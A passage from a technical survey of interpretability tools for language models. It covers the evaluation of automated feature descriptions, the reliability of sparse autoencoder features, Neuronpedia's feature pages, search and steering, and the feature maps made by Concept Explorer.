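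The precision and recall figures somewhat understate the quality of the descriptions, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, while GPT-4 wrote the descriptions from the strongest examples. Their scores were also almost uncorrelated with the original ones (−0.1), but this is weak evidence against the original score in general, since all 300 descriptions had original scores in the narrow range above 0.8.

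Their second test checked whether the neurons causally affect the model's output. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is". If a set of neurons represents the year, then replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The researchers ran such tests for numbers, verbs, times and places, which together cover about 27% of all the descriptions. They ranked the neurons in three ways: by GPT-4's descriptions and scores, at random, and by how selectively each neuron fired on the relevant words. They then replaced the activations of a growing share of the neurons, starting from the top of each ranking.

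Neurons ranked by description did about as well as random ones on every task except numbers. Neurons ranked by activation did far better, and in the first layer the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the effect. The layers therefore contained useful neurons that GPT-4's descriptions mostly failed to identify. However, the ranking by activation had an advantage because it used the test's own words. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer, which suggests that one neuron may be too small a unit for this kind of test, however good its description.

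Later methods take some account of how a feature affects the model's output, which earlier methods neglected. EleutherAI studied a feature that fired on assorted function words and punctuation, so the language model describing it found no pattern. Given a list of the tokens whose logits the feature raised most, which included "her" and "she", the model described the feature as related to female pronouns. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) adds an intervention score, which measures how well a description fits what happens to the output when someone changes the feature. According to the paper, this score accounts for features that the earlier scores miss.

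The descriptions can also be vague. More than 30% of GPT-4's contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues note that it is unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. They suggest that descriptions might be better written in a programming language. Code would be easier to test, but harder to search and read in an explorer.

### How reliably features fire

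A false positive in Huang and colleagues' test could mean that GPT-4 described the neuron badly or that the neuron fires on an arbitrary subset of the cases. The difference matters more for the features of a sparse autoencoder, which only approximate what the model represents. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separated these two explanations by leaving out the description. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a feature and had it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires.

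The main test used a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Most features did well. Among 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. These would look like good features on a feature page, because the passages they fire on have a clear theme.

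The new passages might have been poor imitations, so the researchers ran a blind comparison. Human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it. The failures therefore seem to come from the features rather than from poor imitation.

The proportion of unreliable features may be higher than 6% in the whole dictionary, because Tian and colleagues excluded features that were too rare to yield 15 examples in two million tokens, and features that often stopped firing when the researchers shortened the passage to about 20 tokens. These filters removed 79% of the features in the million-feature dictionaries.

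Larger dictionaries were also less reliable, with average sensitivity of 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries with a million features, compared with 0.92–0.94 in those with 65,000. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a specific feature fires instead of a general one on some inputs. For example, a mathematics feature might stay off on a passage about algebra because an algebra feature fires instead. Better descriptions cannot fix this. The Matryoshka autoencoder, designed to avoid the problems of large dictionaries, showed the same decline.

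In the study's early trials, the researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini an automated description along with the examples, and the passages it wrote activated the feature less often than when it had only the examples. After reading samples, the researchers concluded that the descriptions were sometimes too general.

### Human ratings across the whole range

People, rather than language models, can grade descriptions, but human studies have often had the same bias towards strong activations. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), these studies usually show raters the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the description fits them. This measures only recall, and only for the neuron's highest activations.

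In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept across a whole image dataset. Having three people label every image for one description would cost about $600. The researchers chose 90 images for each description, favouring those likely to affect the correlation most, based on the neuron's activation and an image model's estimate of whether the concept was present. They then corrected for the uneven sampling. They estimate this reduced the cost about thirtyfold.

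Mistakes by the raters were the other difficulty. Individual raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. Suppose that a concept appears in 1% of images and that two raters both report seeing it. The probability that it is there is

$$\frac{0.87^2 \times 0.01}{0.87^2 \times 0.01 + 0.13^2 \times 0.99} \approx 0.31$$

so a majority vote would usually be wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues used this kind of calculation to combine the ratings, with the image model's estimate in place of the fixed 1%. They could then grade 1,000 descriptions for $720.

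The study compared the five description methods that had done best in an automated comparison, using 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. The average correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.19. Even a perfect description would not reach 1, because a yes-or-no label can't match a graded activation, and the remaining label noise also lowers the scores, but these figures are still low.

The two methods that use language models to write free-form descriptions scored about 0.12. The winner, Linear Explanations, chooses from a fixed list of concepts but looks for the best fit over the whole activation range. Oikarinen and colleagues think it won because it used the whole range, while the language models focused on the strongest examples and so wrote descriptions that were too specific. They expect the language-model methods to do better on sparse autoencoder features, which they did not test.

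Linear Explanations can also describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. In the automated comparison on a layer of the ResNet-50 classifier, one version of the method scored 0.18 when it used one concept per neuron and 0.29 when it used an average of 4.4. Part of the low accuracy therefore comes from limiting each description to one concept.

### Several meanings and several kinds of failure

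Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to language models in *NeuronScope*. Their system first writes a deliberately broad description of the examples that activate a neuron strongly. It then breaks the description into single conditions, groups similar conditions into separate meanings, and describes each meaning. It revises each of these descriptions over about five rounds, based on how well the description correlates with the real activations. The examples come from both chatbot conversations and web text, which partly protects against the BERT illusion.

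NeuronScope found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. The revisions raised the scores by 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of the Llama model. This compares NeuronScope with and without the revision step, so it supports using feedback more than it supports dividing neurons into meanings. The method still starts from the strongest activations, so it does less to fix descriptions that fail on weak ones.

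A description could fail because of the language model that wrote it or because of the feature itself, and a single score doesn't distinguish the two. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built the explorer *DECODE* to help users tell these cases apart. It shows descriptions by three different language models, highlights the phrases on which they agree, and gives each description three scores, including detection and fuzzing. The user compares the descriptions and scores with 20 examples from across the activation range, then assigns the feature to one of five categories. A classifier learns from these choices and labels the remaining features.

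Three researchers with experience in interpretability each spent about two hours on a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma 2 9B and made between 138 and 168 judgements by hand. The totals below include the classifier's labels.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation: the examples have no common pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
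| Missed syntax: the descriptions omit a pattern in the wording | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context: the descriptions omit a topic or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Incoherent splitting: two features divide a concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

If the labels are right, about half of the features have accurate descriptions and most of the rest are features that no description could fit, so better describers would help with only a small share of the failures. But the exact proportions are unreliable, because nearly all of the labels come from the classifier, which was not very accurate. Kim and colleagues compared the classifier's labels and the experts' own judgements with a more careful set of labels for 233 features, which one of the researchers made with help from Claude Opus 4.8. On an accuracy measure that weights the five categories equally and has a maximum of 1, the experts scored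 0.60–0.65 and the classifier 0.23–0.29. The 233 features were harder than average, so the classifier probably did better on the rest.

When Kim and colleagues applied fixed thresholds to the automated scores, without any human judgement, 58% of the noisy features in the careful set were classed as well explained. The experts, using their classifiers, correctly identified 67–87% of the noisy features, while the thresholds identified 10%.

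Some failures were visible only when an expert compared two features. One feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Both descriptions were accurate, but a user could not have learned about the gap from either one. The order in which people looked at the evidence also affected their judgements. One expert read the descriptions before the examples and later reversed three judgements, which Kim and colleagues attribute to anchoring. Another wanted to test features on new text, which Neuronpedia's live box allows but DECODE does not.

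## Neuronpedia's feature pages

Neuronpedia puts its live box on the same page as a feature's descriptions, examples and statistics. The page's layout comes largely from Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues' 2023 paper came with a browser for the features of 90 dictionaries. For each feature, the browser showed activating passages, the tokens whose logits the feature raises or lowers, and the effect of ablation. It underlined a token in blue if the model predicted it less well without the feature, and in red if the model predicted it better. In a second view, the user chose one of 25 passages and saw every feature that was active on each token.

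Bricken and colleagues divided each feature's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled passages from all of them to avoid relying on top-activating examples. One of the researchers then rated 412 intervals without knowing whether each came from a feature or a neuron. A score of 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis, and a score above 8 meant that the unit was fairly easy to interpret. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons.

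In 2024, Templeton and colleagues used a similar browser for Claude 3 Sonnet and added a map of related features. OpenAI published a viewer for features from GPT-2 small and GPT-4 the same year. Each company's browser covered only its own models. Callum McDougall reproduced Anthropic's layout in an open library, SAEVis, and Neuronpedia built its pages on that library. Neuronpedia's code now also works with SAEDashboard, a similar library.

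### One page, panel by panel

Feature 20156 in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, appears from its Neuronpedia page to respond to dashboards. Its ID, `gemma-2-9b-it@9-gemmascope-res-131k:20156`, gives the model, the dictionary and the feature's number. The dictionary has 131,072 features and covers the residual stream after layer 9. It belongs to Gemma Scope, an open suite of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind introduced for safety researchers in *Gemma Scope* (2024). According to the page's configuration panel, the stored examples come from 24,576 passages of 128 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text.

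The page has two descriptions of the feature, each labelled with the model that wrote it and the method it used. GPT-4o mini wrote "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code", using a method adapted from OpenAI's neuron viewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote "dashboard", using one of Neuronpedia's own methods. The method determines what information the describing model receives. In one of Neuronpedia's methods, the model receives 24 tokens around each peak in activation and the ten tokens that the feature promotes most, so the description may concern what activates the feature, what the feature does, or both.

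Descriptions of the same feature can disagree completely. Feature 25 in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary has three descriptions on its Neuronpedia page: "numerical values or specific data points related to scientific or medical measurements", "file paths or code" and "bend followed by punctuation". For another feature, whose top example contains the phrase "non-consecutively included", Neuronpedia lists the descriptions "con", which describes the token, and "science/tech", which describes the topic of the passage. Users can vote on descriptions and add their own, and some descriptions have a score out of 100.

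Example passages appear below the descriptions, with each token shaded by its activation. The passages with the strongest activations come first, followed by some from lower ranges, which can greatly change a reader's interpretation of the feature. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of their training tokens. Of the tokens that activated the feature, 81% were in Arabic script, but the share was 25% among the weakest activations and 98% among those above 5.

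Equal intervals hide how common each activation strength is. Suppose a feature's maximum activation is 11 and 900 of its 1,000 activations are below 1. A browser that shows five examples from each of 11 intervals gives the bottom interval an eleventh of the space, although it contains 90% of the activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* makes this criticism of Anthropic's browser and suggests printing the share of activations next to each interval. It notes that Anthropic's own automated ratings classed the Golden Gate Bridge feature's median activation as "irrelevant" to the bridge, and estimates from a graph that fewer than 10% of activations are strong enough to fit the name.

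Templeton and colleagues are less concerned about weak activations, because the largest ones affect the model's behaviour most. This is reasonable for learning what a feature mainly does, but weak activations matter more when the feature is used as a detector. A detector that reported an error whenever the code-error feature fired would give many false positives, and with a higher threshold it would miss some real errors.

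The histogram shows how often the feature fires at each strength, and the density is the share of tokens on which it fires. Feature 20156 has a density of 0.003%, or roughly 94 of the 3.1 million sampled tokens. An average token activates about 121 of the dictionary's 131,072 features, so an average feature fires on about 0.09% of tokens, about 30 times as often as feature 20156.

The density can cast doubt on a description before the user reads any examples. Neuronpedia describes one feature as "occurrences of the word 'test' in various contexts", but its density is 2.54%, or one token in 39. The word "test" is much rarer than that in ordinary text, so the feature must also fire on many other tokens. Feature 1524 in a dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has the opposite problem. Its description is very specific, "references to updates and design-related content in the context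 of comics or furniture", but its density rounds to 0.000%, which means it fired on fewer than 16 tokens in the sample. With so few examples, GPT-4o mini may have described a pattern that was only a coincidence.

**Promoted and suppressed tokens.** These lists estimate what the feature does to the model's output. The unembedding matrix $W_U$, which the model uses to turn its final vector into logits, has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the feature's direction $d$ gives one number per token:

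$$\ell = W_U\, d$$

Suppose $d$ is (1, 0.5), the row for "dashboard" is (2, 0.4) and the row for "wine" is (−0.4, 0.2). The dot products of $d$ with these rows are 2.2 and −0.3. The real page lists 2.08 for "dashboard" and −0.32 for "wine". All ten of the most promoted tokens are forms of "dashboard" or "dash". The suppressed tokens, which also include "bite" and "EconPapers", are probably noise, since they have no obvious theme and no value below −0.36. Bricken and colleagues suspect that most small logit weights are interference from superposition.

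A matching list is useful evidence because the autoencoder's training doesn't use these effects. Bricken and colleagues had Claude describe features from their activations alone, then use each description to judge whether the feature promotes a given token. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

For feature 20156, however, the match may be partly trivial. The residual stream still contains the original token's vector, and Gemma uses the same vectors to read tokens as to predict them. A feature that only detects the word "dashboard" would therefore tend to promote it as well. The calculation also covers only the direct route to the output, and more than 30 layers come between this feature and the final vector. A single list for the whole feature also cannot show how logit contributions vary between tokens. Apollo Research,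 an AI safety organisation, has published static feature pages that list the contributions separately for each token in a passage. For its feature 447, both their size and their order change from one token to the next. An activation of 0.83 on "this" adds 4.7 to the logit for "ixel", but a weaker activation of 0.56 on a colon adds 5.8.

**Similar features.** This panel ranks other features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles:

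$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert\,\lVert d_j \rVert}$$

Templeton and colleagues found that neighbours by this measure usually have related meanings. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio are close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away. The panel also helps users find narrower versions of a feature. For example, one San Francisco feature in Claude 3 Sonnet's smallest dictionary corresponds to two features in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest.

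Some pages also compare the feature with the model's neurons. For one feature of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the neuron with the largest weight in the feature's direction accounts for only 0.8% of the total weight, and the neuron most correlated with the feature has a correlation of 0.13. These values are so low that looking at neurons one by one would not have revealed the feature.

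The live **test box** shows the feature's activation on each token of text the user enters. Some hosted feature sets lack it. Neuronpedia's *Gated SAE for Llama3-8B-Instruct*, for example, tells users to contact the team if they want live search.

### Finding a feature

Users can search the descriptions, and Neuronpedia ranks the results by similarity of meaning, so a description can match without containing the exact search word. The search can cover the whole site, one model or one dictionary. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, a project that used Neuronpedia to look for Eiffel Tower features in Llama 3.1 8B, found candidates in every layer with a published dictionary, from layer 3 to layer 27. Someone who wants to study a single Eiffel Tower feature therefore has to choose among them, and the descriptions give little help.

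Users can also search by prompt, which doesn't rely on the features' descriptions. The user enters a passage, the server runs it through the model, and the site lists the features that fired most strongly. Neuronpedia's example is a sentence about Charles Dickens's novel *Great Expectations*. By default, the search ranks features by their highest activation anywhere in the sentence. If the user selects the title's two words, the search instead ranks features by the sum of their activations on those words, and the first result is a feature that fires on "Great" and has little to do with Dickens. The user can also restrict the results to certain layers. In April 2025, Neuronpedia added a search that lists the top features for each token separately.

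If a feature's description is wrong, a user can't find it with a description search but can find it with a prompt search, if they think of a prompt that activates it. A prompt search returns whatever features are active, including those for grammar, punctuation and position, so the user has to work out which ones matter.

### From a guess to a test that could fail

A demonstration from Neuronpedia's 2024 launch as a research platform used feature 21474 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, which seemed to be about Star Wars. The tester entered a sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine, and the feature fired on both names. This is consistent with a Star Wars feature, but also with a feature for fictional characters or unusual names. A sentence about Gandalf and Sauron would have tested those alternatives.

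For feature 20156, the two descriptions and the promoted tokens suggest at least three guesses. The feature might respond to software dashboards, to the word "dashboard" in any sense, or to words that begin with "dash". Four sentences are enough to separate them:

| Sentence for the test box | Software dashboards | The word "dashboard" | Words beginning with "dash" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dashboard shows yesterday's sales. | fires | fires | fires |
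| He left his sunglasses on the truck's dashboard. | silent | fires | fires |
| This web page charts every server's memory use. | fires | silent | silent |
| Add a dash of salt. | silent | silent | fires |

Most people would try the first sentence, but it can't help choose between the three guesses because they all predict the same result. If the feature fires as strongly on the truck sentence as on the sales dashboard, GPT-4o mini's description is too narrow and "dashboard" is better. The third sentence tests whether the feature responds to the idea when the word is absent.

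The user should compare each activation with the feature's maximum, not just check whether it is above zero, because weak activations are often off-topic. It also helps to try several sentences of each kind, in case an unrelated detail causes the result. Writing down predictions before testing the sentences helps too, because it is easy to reinterpret the feature afterwards to fit the results, for example by deciding that a truck's dashboard is a kind of interface.

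If the feature does not fire on the truck's dashboard, the reader can run the same sentence through the prompt search, because another feature may cover that case. Bricken and colleagues, for example, found that their Arabic feature did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but a second Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. The first feature's description, "Arabic script", was accurate about what activated it but too broad to predict when it would fire.

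A guess that passes all four tests still describes only what activates the feature. Bricken and colleagues also trained a dictionary on a model with randomly shuffled weights. Many of the resulting features fired neatly on single tokens, such as "file" or "nature", even though the shuffled model had no useful computation to explain. A clean set of examples for one word is therefore weak evidence about what the model has learned, so the user also needs to intervene on the feature.

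### Steering, and how it compares with asking

Neuronpedia's *Steering* describes a tool that adds features to a model's activations while the model generates text. The user chooses one or more features, sets a strength for each, and can fix the random seed to make the output repeatable. The default and steered replies appear side by side. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* was a public demonstration of the same idea with one feature, but Neuronpedia's tool works for any feature of a model with live inference.

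With $s$ for the strength and $d$ for the feature's direction, the default method is

$$x' = x + s\,d$$

Templeton and colleagues instead used clamping, which sets the feature to a fixed value. If a feature is already at 3, clamping it to 10 adds 7 times its direction, whereas steering with a strength of 10 adds the full 10. Neuronpedia has two other steering methods. One multiplies the part of the activations that lies along the direction and leaves the rest unchanged. The other only keeps that part from exceeding a limit. The table shows the results of all three methods with a strength of 2 and a direction of (1, 0).

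| Activations x | Add | Multiply | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (5, 4) | (6, 4) | (2, 4) |
| (0, 4) | (2, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |

In the second row, the concept is absent, and only the additive method introduces it. The cap is better suited to limiting something the model already does. Neuronpedia uses it in a demonstration that keeps a model from drifting from its usual assistant persona.

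Steering can refute a guess about what a feature does. If adding feature 20156 to a prompt about gardening never makes the model mention dashboards, at any strength that leaves the text readable, the feature has less influence than its list of promoted tokens suggests. Positive results need more caution because they may depend on the prompt. Templeton and colleagues got Claude 3 Sonnet to rewrite faulty code correctly by suppressing the code-error feature, but only after adding a marker for a new line of code to the prompt, and they describe the effect as sensitive to the prompt's details. One striking reply, which a user can save and share with a link, is therefore much weaker evidence than the same effect across varied prompts.

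AxBench, a benchmark from the Stanford NLP Group, compared steering by sparse autoencoder features with simpler methods. The paper, which Neuronpedia lists among its releases, gives the result in its title, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". Prompting, in which the user asks the model to include a given concept, was the best baseline for steering. Another baseline takes the average activations on text that contains the concept, subtracts the average on text that doesn't, and uses the difference as the steering direction.

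This is a serious problem for anyone who hoped to control models with features from a dictionary. It matters less for testing a hypothesis, where a direction only has to have the predicted effect, not be the best way to produce it. But it weakens the common argument that a feature must be the model's own unit for a concept because steering with it works, since several other directions also work, some of them better.

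Neuronpedia users can partly check this by uploading their own vector, such as one made by subtracting averages, and steering with it on the same prompt and seed as the feature. According to Lin, the site also added AxBench's "concepts" as an alternative to sparse autoencoder features, with their own search. Stanford NLP Group's *Concept* shows one of these concepts in the usual layout, starting with a description and top-activating passages.

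### From a guessing game to a public database

Lin built the first version of Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for GPT-2 small's neurons, using data and code from OpenAI's neuron project. It soon became a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players looked at a neuron's activations and wrote descriptions of the neuron, which a language model scored. The game was meant to collect enough good descriptions to train models to write them.

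Players submitted more than 10,000 descriptions, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. A higher score did not always mean a better description, because the scores came from the simulation method, which often ignored context. If a neuron fired on "cat" only after a colour, as in "black cat", the better description "cat with a color before it" often scored lower than "the word 'cat'".

Sparse autoencoders gave the site a different purpose. Lin messaged Joseph Bloom, who had trained dictionaries for GPT-2 small, to say he had loaded more than 3,000 features from each of the model's 12 layers and added the "Anthropic dashboard". In early 2024, on Bloom's advice, Lin closed the game and turned Neuronpedia into a platform for researchers. Many groups needed somewhere to put their dictionaries, while crowdsourced descriptions served only one research question. The site added an API in March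 2024 so that programs could use its data and tools.

Lin released Neuronpedia's code on 31 March 2025. By then the site had more than 4 terabytes of data for 11 models, including over 60 million features, 50 million descriptions and 3 billion activations. Anyone can now run a private copy with their own model and dictionary, and import the public data. This lets a company study models it will not share, although it still has to pay for the computers.

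The largest later addition was Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's set for the Gemma 3 models. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) report in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that it has more than 64 million features from sparse autoencoders and transcoders across ten models. By late November 2026, the home page listed over 5 terabytes of data and 43 models, counting base and instruction-trained versions separately. The models include Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and members of the Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3 families. The home page's figure of 50 million searchable features is probably out of date, since Gemma Scope 2 alone has more. All the models have public weights, so the site has no pages for Claude or for OpenAI's and Google's strongest models.

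The site also hosts attribution graphs, attention heads and ordinary neurons. According to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, the site adds new methods as groups release them, so that others can use them without their own hardware. These methods are not necessarily validated. When Neuronpedia added pages in April 2026 for a model that OpenAI had trained with mostly zero weights, it warned that the work had not yet been fully checked.

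The announcement *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) also introduced Neuronpedia's "Interpretability Explorer". Despite its name, this is a map of the research field, not a tool for exploring a model. Each node is a topic or a resource, such as a paper, tool, dataset or attempt to repeat an earlier result, and users add items under the relevant topic. The map can help someone find out whether anyone has replicated a paper, but it contains no activations.

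### The same concept in two models

Neuronpedia's pages use the same format for all these models. Each address contains the model, the dictionary and the feature's number, and inserting "api/feature" into it returns the page's data in machine-readable form. In a reply quoted under *Announcing Neuronpedia*, Lin asks users not to do this 100,000 times in a loop and offers a copy of the data instead.

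The common format makes it easy to open pages from two models, but their features have no common numbering. Each dictionary's numbers come from its own training run, so feature 20156 in Gemma 2 9B is unrelated to feature 20156 anywhere else. Even within one model, *Llama3.1-8B*, Neuronpedia lists dictionaries from two groups, OpenMOSS and EleutherAI, and the same number refers to different features in each.

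Neuronpedia has several candidates for the dashboard feature in other models. One, in Llama 3.1 8B, is a doubtful match. Its most promoted token is "Dashboard", and its density is 0.003%, the same as in Gemma 2 9B. But its top logit value is only 0.10, compared with 2.17 in Gemma, though this may just reflect how each model and dictionary scales its vectors. A bigger concern is that the list also includes "Walsh" and a Russian word for "helps" at 0.07, which suggests that much of the list is noise.

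Gemma 3 27B has less obvious candidates for a dashboard feature. One feature on Neuronpedia promotes "plotly", "mapbox", "dash" and "dropdown". These tokens suggest the Plotly charting library and its Dash framework for building dashboards, which is a narrower concept than dashboards in general. Another feature is described as "managed dashboard projects", but its promoted tokens include "Resolved" and "tidy", and its density is 0.000%. A search of descriptions for "dashboard" could return this feature, and a user who read only the descriptions might accept it.

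Densities are also hard to compare because the pages use different text samples. The Gemma 3 pages use 238,145 passages of 512 tokens from chatbot conversations, about 122 million tokens, while the Gemma 2 page uses 3.1 million tokens of general text. A density of 0.000% could therefore mean up to about 600 activations on the Gemma 3 page but no more than 15 on the earlier Llama page about comics and furniture. A feature might also be more common in one model's sample because people mention its concept more often in conversations than in general text.

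Some models need changes to the feature page. In OpenAI's model with mostly zero weights, a neuron's positive and negative activations are both meaningful, so Lin and colleagues show examples of each side by side and describe them separately. One neuron activates positively on the Python keyword "for" and negatively on the function "sorted". The model handles only Python, and the usual methods for describing neurons gave unhelpful labels such as "snippets of code", so Neuronpedia also wrote a new method for it.

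A community tool, NP-Feature-Compare by Melissa Wessel, shows any two Neuronpedia features side by side. Its example pairs a feature from the base version of Gemma 3 4B with one from the version trained to follow instructions. The tool makes it easy to see differences in their examples and promoted tokens, but the user still has to do the difficult part, choosing which two features to compare.

Cosine similarity can't be used to match features between two separately trained models, because their coordinates have no common meaning and their vectors often differ in number of dimensions. Bricken and colleagues matched features by behaviour instead. They ran two models on the same 41 million tokens and looked for the feature in the second model whose activations correlated best with those of the first model's Arabic feature. The best match had a correlation of 0.91 and also responded to Arabic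 script. The best matches for their DNA and Hebrew features had correlations of 0.92, and the best match for their feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, had a correlation of 0.85.

These conditions were favourable because the two models had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. Gemma and Llama divide text into tokens differently, so comparing them would first require aligning the tokens, perhaps by adding up activations over whole words. A user can make a small comparison with Neuronpedia's test boxes by running the same 20 or 30 sentences on both features, including the ones about the truck's dashboard and the dash of salt, and checking whether the results match on the difficult cases.

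A feature may have no match in another dictionary, even one trained on the same model. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* takes 22 safety-related features from Claude 3 Sonnet's smallest dictionary, looks for counterparts among the features that Anthropic listed from the largest, and finds seven. A commenter replied that Anthropic's list was not exhaustive and that a full search would probably turn up more. Failing to find a dashboard feature in a second model is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, because either the dictionary or the search may have missed it.

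## Concept Explorer, SAEfarer and other overviews of large feature sets

A feature page only helps a user who already knows which feature to open. Neuronpedia's searches narrow the choice, but they need a word or a prompt to start from, so they are poor at finding features that nobody thought to look for. Kim and colleagues also criticize Neuronpedia for giving users little guidance on which of its thousands of features to inspect for problems. Several tools start from the whole set of features instead. Some draw a map that places similar features close together, and others rank the features by a measure relevant to the user's task.

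In 2024 the interpretability company Goodfire published an interactive map of its features for Llama 3.3 70B. According to Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, many of the isolated points were features for formatting tokens or text that recurs in every chat, such as the model's knowledge cutoff date. An isolated point therefore doesn't necessarily represent a rare concept. Goodfire suggests that these points may be isolated because the vectors for formatting tokens are unusually large or because the model memorised the repeated text. The company deprecated the demo in February 2026.

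### Concept Explorer

Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, introduced Concept Explorer, which maps features at several levels of detail. They tried it on 36,864 features from layer 27 of SmolLM2, a small open language model. They ran 1.7 million sentences through the model and kept the 16 passages that activated each feature most. GPT-5 mini used these passages to write a description of each feature, and an embedding model turned the descriptions into vectors, with similar meanings getting similar vectors. The HUMAP algorithm then arranged the vectors on a flat map. A feature's position therefore depends only on its description, not on its direction in the model.

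HUMAP, which Marcílio-Jr, Eler and colleagues (2021) presented in a paper of the same name, builds the map from the bottom up. It connects each point to its nearest neighbours, with a strength of

$$p = e^{-(d-\rho)/\sigma}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the neighbour, $\rho$ is the distance to the closest neighbour, and $\sigma$ adjusts for how crowded the area is. Suppose a description has neighbours at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and $\sigma$ is 0.2. The strengths are 1, 0.61 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, which are the probabilities that a random walk will step from this description to each neighbour. HUMAP runs many such walks, and the most visited points become landmarks, which form the next level up. Landmarks count as similar if the regions around them overlap. Repeating the process gives coarser and coarser levels.

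The user starts at a coarse level, where each circle is a landmark and its size shows how large a region it represents. Selecting a landmark opens the features in its region on the level below. HUMAP uses the landmarks' existing positions to guide the new layout, so the user can keep track of their place in the map. A side panel shows the selected feature's description and top-activating passages.

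Marcílio-Jr and Eler treat a feature as potentially rare if it lies far from any dense group or has a small region. Within a cluster of punctuation features, they found one that specialises in dashes and list markers. They also opened a landmark that represented 20 features for symbols and markers, and found smaller groups for programming tokens, list separators and annotations such as "@Override" in Java code.

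These finds are plausible, but "rare" here means only that few other features have similar descriptions. The map doesn't use how often a feature fires, so a feature that fires often but has an odd description would also look rare. The dash feature might also be an accident of training. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that features that don't reappear when researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder often have descriptions about surface form, such as punctuation, capitalisation or short strings of letters. Retraining the SmolLM2 dictionary would show whether the dash feature comes back.

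### A cluster that came from the prompt

Marcílio-Jr and Eler put double angle brackets around a token to show GPT-5 mini that it had activated a feature. Their appendix lists 21 features in a group called "Markers", and at least 16 of the descriptions are about double angle brackets. One describes a feature that fires on the bracketed token "regardless of its lexical content". Another describes the brackets around a full stop in "help.syncfusion.com" as a way of disguising web addresses.

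GPT-5 mini almost certainly mistook the researchers' marks for part of the text. The second feature may simply respond to full stops in web addresses, and the first may have no clear pattern at all. HUMAP still grouped them because their descriptions are similar, and Marcílio-Jr and Eler include these "placeholder markers" among the concepts they found. A map built from descriptions includes their errors and can make them more convincing, because a strange description that would look like a mistake on its own looks like a concept in a cluster of 16. Running the same passages through GPT-5 mini with a different kind of marking would have exposed the problem.

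Accurate descriptions can also mislead if many features share them. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that researchers had described by hand. The features had only 235 different descriptions, and 82.1% shared theirs with at least one other feature. The description "plural nouns" covered 101 features. A map of descriptions would put all 101 in the same place, although the researchers noted that some fire in algebra and others in scientific text.

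The overlap is probably smaller in most dictionaries, because these descriptions averaged only three words and many concerned a few points of grammar. GPT-5 mini wrote much longer descriptions for Concept Explorer, but it still described all 17 of the punctuation features in the appendix as responding to the ends or boundaries of sentences, clauses or phrases. McCann proposes a test for this problem. A language model is given one passage that activates the feature and another that activates only a similar feature, and has to use the description to tell which is which. If "plural nouns" fits both features equally well, the model will be right about half the time.

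A simpler precaution is to leave out badly described features. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) did this for an image model, dropping features whose best description scored below a threshold before drawing the map. This makes the map more reliable but hides the features that nobody has described well, which may be the ones a user looking for surprises most needs to see.

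### What a flat map distorts

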